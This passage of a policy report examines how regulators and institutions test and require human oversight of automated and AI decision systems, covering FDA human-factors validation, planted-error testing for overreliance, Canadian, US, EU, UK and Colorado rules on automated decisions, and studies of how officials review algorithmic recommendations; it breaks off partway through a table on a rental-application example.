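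The standard does not cover the control of risks from "abnormal use", such as deliberately ignoring safety information. If a nurse skips a check that the manual requires, the manufacturer might call this abnormal use. But use is abnormal only if no further reasonable change to the interface could control the risk, so the label is wrong if a reasonable change to the screen would have led her to do the check.

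### What manufacturers submit to the FDA

On 29 May 2026, the FDA finalised separate guidance on what to include in an application, replacing a draft from December 2022. The guidance has applied since 1 August. In the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public meeting, officials explain the guidance's three categories with examples.

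| Category | What the manufacturer submits | FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a short summary | Software that detects gastrointestinal lesions gets a new algorithm but keeps its interface |
| 2 | Reasons why a validation test is not needed in the application | An implanted infusion pump gets a larger reservoir |
| 3 | A full report with the validation test | The same pump's monochrome programming screen gives way to a colour touchscreen |

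The FDA's draft guidance put a new device with any critical task in Category 3. The final version lets a manufacturer argue for Category 2 based on the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing risk controls (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*).

It is unclear how this would work for a deterioration alert. An alert that shows only a single flag can make overreliance more likely because it gives the nurse no evidence for judging whether it is right, but its manufacturer could argue that the interface is about as simple as possible. The FDA declined to define complexity at the meeting, partly because AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what counts as complex.

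The categories determine only what goes into the application, so a manufacturer may still have to test the device and keep the results. Lenz expects reviewers to ask for the results in many cases anyway, and thinks inspectors may look at them more closely.

### Why fifteen users can miss overreliance

If a problem affects 10% of users, the chance that at least one of 15 participants has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%. For a problem that affects 5%, the chance falls to 54%. The FDA's minimum of 15 participants comes from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Groups of 15 of them found an average of 97% of the known problems and never fewer than 90%, so most of those problems must have affected many users. The FDA warns that the chance of finding a problem varies with the person, the task and the problem itself.

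This method is suited to detecting a confusing button, because every participant can press it. But testers can observe overreliance only when the AI is wrong. Suppose software labels chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not, and 5% of its labels are wrong. A test with 20 randomly chosen X-rays would contain one wrong label on average, and 36% of such tests would contain none. If all 15 radiologists saw the same 20 correctly labeled images, they could all perform perfectly without the test showing whether they would reject a wrong label.

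The testers might not record an accepted wrong label as a mistake either. In the FDA's 2016 text, a use error is an act or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected and is not caused solely by device failure. Accepting a wrong label without looking at the X-ray is therefore a use error if the manufacturer expects radiologists to examine every X-ray themselves, but only a software error if it expects them to accept the labels.

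Validation tests are also mainly qualitative. The FDA wants manufacturers to find the causes of errors, but does not expect them to measure how often each error occurs or to meet a numerical limit. Frequency matters for overreliance, because nearly every radiologist will accept a wrong label at some point and seeing one do so reveals little.

Measuring the frequency takes many more observations. To estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a test needs about

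n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent observations. If radiologists accept half of the wrong labels and the margin is 10 percentage points, *n* is about 96. With randomly chosen X-rays, it would take roughly 1,900 readings to collect 96 wrong labels. The testers therefore have to plant errors, preferably real ones that the software made in earlier tests. The study of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan also used planted errors.

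Fifteen radiologists who each saw seven wrong labels would provide 105 observations, but these would not be independent, because some people are more trusting than others. With *m* observations per person and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the effective number is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If *ρ* is 0.2, the 105 observations carry about as much information as 48 independent ones, and the margin grows to 14 points. Getting the margin down to 10 points would take about 31 radiologists. The seven wrong labels should also vary between participants, or the result may depend on whether those mistakes are easy to spot.

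Planted errors can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In the life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen the aid fail once were much more likely to catch its next failure of the same kind. A test with several obvious errors may therefore measure how people behave once they are suspicious. Hiding seven wrong labels among 140 X-rays would keep the error rate at 5%, though at a minute per image the session would last more than two hours. Testers could also use the 133 correct labels to measure how often radiologists reject good advice.

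A small test can still reveal a severe problem. If 12 of 15 radiologists accept the same wrong label, the manufacturer has good reason to change the design. But if none of them accepts it, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 18%, since at that rate all 15 would reject the label about one time in twenty.

### Reader studies

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same medical images with and without AI. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices distinguishes this from a standalone test, which measures the software's accuracy without a clinician. Reader studies are typically the main evidence for AI that helps clinicians interpret images, because they show whether the intended users do better with the tool.

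Such a study can show an overall improvement even when users over-rely on the software. Suppose radiologists read X-rays with and without the pneumonia software and get these invented results.

| Correct readings per 1,000 | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software right (950 readings) | 817 | 912 |
| Software wrong (50 readings) | 33 | 18 |
| Total | 850 | 930 |

The software raises overall accuracy from 85% to 93%, which is a good reason to use it. But on the X-rays it mislabels, the radiologists' accuracy falls from 66% to 36%. A manufacturer that reports only overall accuracy would not reveal this drop, although it could report results separately for X-rays the software labeled correctly and incorrectly without collecting more data. Those separate results would be imprecise in a small study. In a study of 200 X-rays, the software would mislabel about ten, and adding more radiologists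 would not add more kinds of mistake.

In some reader studies, clinicians record their own opinion before seeing the AI's. People defer less to advice that they see after making up their minds, so the results may be too favourable for software that displays its label as soon as the image opens. A study that only compares the software with no software also cannot show whether an on-screen warning or explanation helped, because that would require some clinicians to use a version without that feature.

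The number of cleared AI devices that had a reader study is hard to find. The 2026 review covered which devices had been tested on patient outcomes, whereas reader studies measure diagnoses. Many devices also don't involve images that clinicians could reread. To test a deterioration alert in a comparable way, the manufacturer would have to give nurses simulated patients, with and without the alert.

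The FDA's draft goes somewhat beyond the usual test of critical tasks. It warns that users of AI devices are prone to misinterpret information, especially if they have little training, must act urgently or cannot see a biological reason for the output. For complex devices, it suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the output and what they did next. However, it does not ask manufacturers to include deliberately wrong outputs in testing, even though a nurse could find a warning about dialysis patients, explain it correctly and still follow a wrong alert.

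### How aviation compares

Pilots have long used simulators to practise for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. An instructor can make an instrument fail at a chosen moment. Planting errors is easier with diagnostic software, since a tester only has to load old cases with known answers. But a radiologist may start using new software after a short demonstration, while airline pilots train on each type of aircraft before they fly passengers.

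European aviation rules for AI are still at an early stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2), and addresses topics including human factors, ethics and technical assurance. EASA drafted it in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight.

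Slides about EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, show that the agency moved overreliance to its human factors objectives. This makes sense because human factors specialists can test whether pilots or controllers notice an AI's mistakes. The final rules will determine whether they have to. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) was still describing NPA 2025-07 alongside its other AI work in a paper for a September 2026 conference.

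EASA is planning for increasingly autonomous systems. In its earlier concept paper, Level 2 includes systems that make decisions automatically while a person oversees them, and a newer draft extends to Level 3. A test in which people accept or reject recommendations would not be enough for such systems. Participants would also have to notice the system's mistakes without being prompted.

### Cost and realism

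Testing for overreliance is expensive because the participants must be real users. Two-hour sessions take up 30 working hours with 15 radiologists and 192 with 96. Comparing two designs takes even more people. If each radiologist saw one wrong label, a study would need about 170 radiologists per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new screen reduced acceptance of the wrong label from 50% to 35%. Small manufacturers could not afford this for every product. It would be more reasonable to require such large studies where a missed error could kill someone and no later check would catch it, and to rely on small tests and reader-study data elsewhere.

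Participants know they are being tested, so they may be more careful than they would be at work. The FDA's advice to add distractions and realistic conditions helps, but a session of a few hours can't reproduce months of routine, in which a nurse who has seen an alert be right for weeks may stop checking it. Testing in a working hospital is more realistic, although the FDA notes that participants in clinical studies generally get different training and closer supervision than ordinary users. Planting errors in the device's output there could also harm patients. Manufacturers can instead plant errors in tests that use past cases or simulated patients. To study real use, they can record how often clinicians disagree with the device and who turns out to be right.

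### Software updates

A validation test records how people used one version of a device. In the FDA's lesion detector example, the manufacturer improves the algorithm but doesn't change the interface. This change falls in Category 1, and a two-paragraph statement is enough. The FDA reasons that users will see the same screen and perform the same tasks.

Doctors may not perform the same tasks in the same way after an algorithm is updated. Suppose the old version misses 10 lesions in 100 and doctors find five of these themselves, leaving five unnoticed. The new version misses only six, but because misses are rarer, doctors watch less closely and find just one, so five still go unnoticed. These numbers are invented, and in practice some of the improvement might well remain. But neither a standalone test of the new algorithm nor a comparison of the two screens would detect that doctors were catching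 fewer of its misses.

The manufacturer could check whether an update has made doctors less vigilant by repeating the planted-error test with the new version. The participants should be doctors who have already used the update for a few months, since doctors new to it would not yet have had a reason to relax.

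## Human review of automated decisions in government

Before selling its software, a manufacturer can test whether people catch the software's mistakes. Governments that automate decisions about benefits, permits or visas more often rely on a rule requiring an official to review the case or make the final decision. The rule must specify which decisions need an official and how much the official must do for the review to count.

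### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, uses a score to determine when an official is needed. It applies to most federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that only assists an officer, for example by recommending that a benefit be refused or by summarising an applicant's file. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by leaving the final decision to a person. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, systems from before April 2020 that have not changed significantly, or software that only applies a clear legal rule such as a minimum age.

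Before using a system, a department fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce risk, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these measures can deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines the system's impact level.

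The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat updated its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in summer 2025, according to IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List*. The 2023 version and the draft of the update, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), both allow a system to decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II and require a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The table combines the current score bands with the draft's more detailed description of the duties.

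| Level | Score | Human involvement | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide alone, but staff check its quality and can override it | A public account of how the system works |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | As for Level I | As for Level I, plus individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service or subject to regulatory action |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | An official reviews the output for accuracy and appropriateness and makes the final decision | As for Level II |
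| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | As for Level III | As for Level II |

Under the draft, the individual reasons must include the main factors behind the output and how officers used it. Departments must also record when officials override a system and use these records to find problems. But neither the 2023 text nor the draft requires a department to measure how many wrong recommendations its officials catch.

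The level also depends on the department's own answers. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers software that helps decide whether to recalculate old unemployment insurance claims. The department rated the software's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", reasoning that it would only change the benefit owing or owed. Someone billed for an old overpayment might rate the effect higher. When a department does not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk can put a system in a lower level.

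### A disability benefit claim

Suppose a department builds a tool that reads disability benefit claims from veterans and recommends approving or refusing them. The tool gets 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. It recommends refusing the claim of a veteran with a back injury because it found no record linking the injury to her service. An official must review the recommendation and make the final decision. If he opens the file, he may find evidence of the link in a handwritten note that the tool could not read. If he refuses the claim anyway, the department must give her reasons.

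The department could avoid this review by earning 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk. The deduction would lower its score to 76.5, or 45%, and put the tool in Level II, where it could refuse the veteran without an official looking at her claim. Some of the measures that earn points, such as checks on data quality, could make wrong refusals rarer. Others, such as consultations and privacy protections, might be worthwhile without making any particular refusal more likely to be right. The deduction changes a tool's level only when its score is close to a boundary. In an assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, for example, the score dropped from 54 to 46, but both scores are in Level II under the current bands.

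Veterans Affairs Canada's *Claim Summary Tool* describes a system that summarises a veteran's application and records for an employee, who always makes the decision. If the summary is enough to justify approval, the employee can approve the claim without reading the whole file. Otherwise, the employee must read the whole file before making a final decision.

If the summaries justified approving 600 of 1,000 claims, employees would read only 400 files in full, but these would include every claim they refused. A summary that omits a supporting record would then usually delay the veteran's benefit rather than lead to a refusal. Employees may still not read the full file impartially, because they have already seen a summary that did not support the claim. Wrong approvals get less scrutiny, although Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) states that the summary contains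 links to the original documents. The department reports that it tested the tool by comparing decisions made with and without it, but its public description gives no error rates.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 has a single category, "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

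Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to these systems. They must test a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it, train the people who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency must stop using a system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum replaced one from 2024 that also expected agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of AI-assisted decisions in favour of a human.

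The phrase "principal basis" gives US agencies more room for interpretation than Canadian departments have. An agency could argue that a tool like the veterans' summariser only organises the evidence, so its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The argument would be weaker for claims that employees approve after reading only the summary.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Whether this right applies therefore depends on whether a human took part in the decision at all. Solely automated decisions of this kind are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.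 Public authorities mostly rely on authorisation by law. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

Organisations can try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each result. Regulators have tried to prevent this by disregarding token involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch consultation document, treats a decision as solely automated if no person intervened meaningfully. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the regulator's final guidance expects assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use.

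The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related problem in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and explained its method only in outline. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants whose scores were too low.

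The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If only the bank's decision counted, people would have no effective protection. SCHUFA would not owe the woman information about an automated decision, and the bank could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. De Cooman discusses how the judgment bears on several disputes about Article 22, including what counts as a decision when profiling has several stages and whether nominal human control is enough.

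For example, a contractor might calculate fraud scores for a benefits office. If the office almost always stops payments to people with high scores, the contractor may be making automated decisions even though a caseworker signs each letter. The Court did not specify how often an office must follow a score before it "draws strongly" on that score. A very high rate is evidence that it does, but the office's staff could also have checked each case and found that the score was nearly always right.

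The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the deployer should design its safeguards as if the system were deciding alone. The EDPS does not offer this as a legal interpretation. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to classify suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers formally decided who would be charged and who would enter a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the tool.

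### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge whether human involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling.

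UK organisations can now make solely automated decisions more freely than under the GDPR, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision. For example, if a benefits office persuades a court that its caseworker's brief check was meaningful, this law does not require the office to review the decision again, though the claimant may still have an ordinary right of appeal. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

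The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft requires a reviewer to have real authority, an understanding of the system and the power to override it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that reviewers who tend to "rubber stamp" a system's output might not be meaningfully involved even if they have the authority to change it. Burges Salmon also expects AI agents to make review harder, because one person may struggle to follow everything an agent did before it reached a decision.

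### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns such general standards into things an organisation can check. It is for the EU's own institutions to assess themselves and is not a test of legal compliance. Many of the items deal with causes of overreliance that awareness cannot fix:

- Overseers have a maximum workload for each shift and do no other tasks while they review.
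- At least two people independently check decisions that have legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights.
- Overseers can stop the whole system without fear of reprisal.
- The institution regularly plants errors, where this is safe, and records how accurately and quickly people respond.
- It periodically tests how well people decide without the system.
- It measures how many errors overseers detect and how often they override the system, and reports the results to management.

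The last item needs both measures because an override rate alone does not show whether officials overrode the right cases. Planted errors help because the institution already knows the right answers in those cases.

The checklist also suggests auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%. If an office made 5,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, the sample would contain about ten mistakes. This might be enough to reveal a pattern, such as repeated errors in claims from self-employed people, which the office could then look for in the other 4,500 cases.

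According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is badly designed or unsuitable, and institutions should not use it until they have fixed it. Review by an official can therefore serve as a backup for a system that already works, but it does not justify using a defective one.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), University of Michigan researcher Ben Green objects to human oversight requirements as a whole. He surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, requiring officials to keep discretion over an algorithm's advice, and requiring human involvement to be "meaningful".

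Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. People accept wrong advice from algorithms, reject correct advice, and can introduce their own biases when they override it. Policies that demand meaningful oversight usually rely on explaining the algorithm's advice or giving officials the authority to disagree with it, but he finds little evidence that either solves the problem.

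If this is right, human oversight policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can defend an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. This legitimises a system the agency might otherwise have had to improve or abandon. When the algorithm wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the blame falls on the caseworker who missed the error, not the managers who bought the system or the company that built it. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly warns that inadequate oversight could worsen the effects on people.

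Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify in writing, before adopting an algorithm, why it is suitable for the decision at all. An agency relying on human oversight would also need evidence that people can provide it. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only after democratic approval. For the disability benefit tool, the department could give officials past claims with known outcomes, including some where the tool's recommendation was wrong, and compare their decisions with and without the tool. If officials approved fewer deserving veterans with the tool, the department could not rely on their review to justify using it.

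Canada and the United States already require some of what Green proposes. Canadian departments publish their impact assessments, and both the 2023 directive and the draft require outside experts to review systems at Level II and above. US agencies must test high-impact AI before using it. Green would also require evidence on how officials perform with the system, not just on the system itself.

The public approval he proposes takes time, and the delay harms people if the existing process makes more mistakes than the new one would. A fair test should therefore compare officials using the algorithm with the way the agency decides now, including its backlogs and human errors. Requiring oversight to work nearly perfectly could keep a worse process in place.

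### Experiments with Dutch officials

Officials can perform oversight badly, as Green claims people do, without following algorithms blindly. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments they ran in the Netherlands. Participants made simulated decisions about teachers' jobs. They received a prediction that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it.

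| Experiment | Participants | More adherence to the algorithm than to the expert? | More adherence when the advice fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 | No | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow an unfavourable prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence". Reviewers who behave this way can make a system's results more discriminatory, even if they override it often. For example, if officials correct a tool's mistakes about most applicants but accept the same mistakes about members of a minority, people in that minority will be wrongly refused more often.

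The civil servants showed no such pattern. The researchers attribute this to a scandal shortly before the experiment, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused many thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment had no comparable group from before the scandal.

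The researchers measured automation bias by comparing how much people relied on advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Their result is evidence against the idea that officials defer to advice just because a computer produced it. It does not show that people checked the advice properly, since they might have relied too much on both sources.

### What officials do in real cases

Override rates in government vary widely. In Poland's job centres, staff changed the category the algorithm assigned to a job seeker in fewer than 1% of cases, according to a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. The algorithm sorted people so crudely that it is unlikely to have been right that often. The workload and pressure from managers that the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes more likely explain the low rate.

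Frequent overrides do not necessarily improve decisions, however. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in the United States who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked.

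The evidence most favourable to human review comes from child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of possible abuse or neglect and call workers decide which to investigate. A technical fault once caused the software to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they had not been told about the fault. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points.

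These workers had information beyond the score because they had spoken to the caller or read the allegation, while the algorithm relied on administrative records. An official who sees only the data the system used is less able to review its output. A benefits agency that wants useful review should therefore give its officials information the system lacks, for instance by letting them phone the claimant.

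### What review offers besides accuracy

Defenders of human review can accept much of Green's evidence and still want officials to take part in decisions. Benefit rules often give officials discretion, such as a power to accept a late claim for "good cause". A system can estimate how officials have used this power in the past, but a claimant who missed the deadline because her house burned down may have no close precedent. Such a case may also have no single right answer against which to count errors. Green's proposal allows for this, because an agency would first have to ask whether an algorithm is suitable for a decision that calls for discretion.

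People can also use human review to challenge a decision. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (2025), adopted by data protection authorities from around the world, supports timely human review on request when an automated decision could significantly affect someone's rights. It also recognises that real human oversight can make institutions more accountable.

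Reviewing a decision on appeal is easier than checking every case in advance. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. An official who checks them all must find one mistake in every 20 files, usually from the same documents the system used. If 100 people appeal, including 30 of those wrongly refused, three in ten appeals are justified. The reviewer also has the claimant's account and perhaps a new medical report. Even a reviewer no more skilled than the first official should catch a larger share of the mistakes in these cases.

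But the other 20 people never appeal. Some may not know they can, and others may be too ill or may assume the computer was right. An appeal also comes after the refusal, when the claimant may already be behind on rent. A right to review can therefore help the people who use it without protecting everyone else. If an agency finds that three in ten appeals succeed, it has good reason to look for similar mistakes among claimants who did not appeal.

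## Notice and explanation laws for people affected by automated decisions

People who want to contest a decision need to know the reasons for it. Notice and explanation laws give them some of this information when a lender, employer or landlord uses an automated system to decide about them. The laws also shift part of the work of catching errors from the operator's staff to the affected person. This makes sense for some errors, such as a false eviction record, because a rejected rental applicant knows at once that she has never been evicted, while a leasing agent would have to search court records. But she sees only her own case, so she cannot tell whether the system scores everyone from her neighbourhood too low, and an applicant whom the system wrongly accepted has no reason to complain.

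### Specific reasons in US credit law

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and it may not just cite its internal standards or a failing score.

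The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways to find the reasons behind a credit score, one of which is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people average 30 points for income, 20 for length of residence and 25 for payment history, and an applicant gets 28, 6 and 20. Her largest shortfalls are 14 points on length of residence and 5 on payment history, so the lender would name those two factors first. In a model whose factors interact, the effect of one factor depends on the others, and the reasons can depend on the method used to calculate them. Some critics conclude that lenders should not use such models.

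The lender can write "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough. This may help the applicant notice an error in her address history, but she can't learn from it what to change.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 saying that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, even when they use complex algorithms, and may not simply tick the closest reason on a sample form. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Withdrawing guidance does not remove the duty, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

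Under a second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender, employer or landlord who rejects someone because of a credit or background report must name the company that supplied it. The person can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors, which the company usually has 30 days to investigate.

### Colorado replaces its 2024 law

Colorado has extended notice and explanation requirements well beyond credit, but only after giving up a more demanding law. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the state's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US to require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The Act also required deployers to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact, give people the principal reasons for unfavourable decisions, and offer correction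 and appeal.

The 2024 Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court (*xAI LLC v. Weiser*, according to Tech Jack Solutions). Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a court order of 27 April 2026 blocked enforcement during the litigation, while Tech Jack Solutions reports that the attorney general agreed to a stay that day. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's pending case might delay the new law too. But in late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the new law's starting date as 1 January 2027.

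According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. These were the parts that required deployers to look for problems across all their decisions, which no individual applicant can do. State discrimination law still applies, and courts must divide fault between developer and deployer. A contract cannot shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. Because of this change, Holland & Knight (2026) think AI vendor contracts need immediate review.

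### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

The duties in Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* apply when a tool's output materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example through a score, ranking or recommendation. Many health organisations, insurers and FDA-regulated devices are fully or partly exempt.

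The law also excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. A summary that leaves out the one document in an applicant's favour can change the outcome as much as a low score, but the applicant would receive no notice. Canada's federal directive, by contrast, covers software that summarises an applicant's file.

Proving that a score affected a recruiter's decision is as hard as proving automation bias. The attorney general's rules deal with this by presuming influence. According to the US Chamber of Commerce's response, the October draft applied the presumption when a decision-maker had reviewed an output about a person and made a decision consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules*, the Chamber's Crenshaw (2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy.

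Crenshaw is right that agreement between a recruiter and a tool is weak evidence that the tool influenced the recruiter. If the recruiter judges 92% of applicants correctly and the tool 88%, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 82% of applicants even if the recruiter never sees the tool's labels. But the employer holds the records of what the recruiter read and when, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce them. The October draft let employers rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial information.

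Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, and that the final text presumes a tool influenced a decision if it scores, ranks or classifies a person and the employer reviews the result "before or during the decision-making process". An employer could therefore avoid the presumption by having recruiters record their decisions before they see the score. Experiments suggest that deciding first makes people defer less to AI, so the rules may encourage better oversight as well as more notices.

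### Notice, explanation and review in Colorado

A deployer must give notice before it uses a covered tool on someone, but a prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough. After an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to get more information, including the tool's name and the types and sources of personal data used.

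The statute does not expressly require reasons, so a deployer could truthfully write that "an automated score contributed to our decision to refuse your application" without revealing what lowered the score. In August, the attorney general's first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required deployers to give the principal reasons. It also treated a deployer that could not accurately explain them as breaking the law. The draft changed before adoption, so the final rules may differ in detail.

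The affected person can ask how to obtain and correct the data used, and can request "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The statute defines this review in more detail than most laws do. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and understand the tool's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors. The reviewer must also "not default to the system output". The duties to consider evidence and not to default to the output address overreliance, but Crenshaw omits both in arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override.

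One example in the August draft fits this definition poorly. A shop's automated system refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without reviewing the underlying evidence. If the credit score was wrong, this review would miss the error. The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review had been meaningful. A reviewer who carefully confirms a correct decision has no such sign to point to, which could encourage needless overrides.

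Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. Until 2030, deployers generally get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected, although knowing or repeated offenders may lose this chance. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The state will therefore depend heavily on affected people to notice and report problems.

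At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time to comply with the draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general promised only to focus early enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

### A rejected rental application

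Suppose a company that manages flats in Denver uses a tool to score applicants from 0 to 100 and refuses anyone below 60. A woman applies on 1 March 2027. A data broker's file on her wrongly includes an eviction judgment against someone else with the same name, so the tool scores her 41. The company refuses her on 4 March. The table shows the slowest timetable the August draft's deadlines would allow if she responds to each message on the day she gets it.

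| Date | Step | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A notice beside the application form tells her that the company uses an automated tool | Statute |
| 3 April | The company describes the refusal, the tool's role and her rights | Statute |
| 3 April | The same letter gives the main reasons and her score | August draft |
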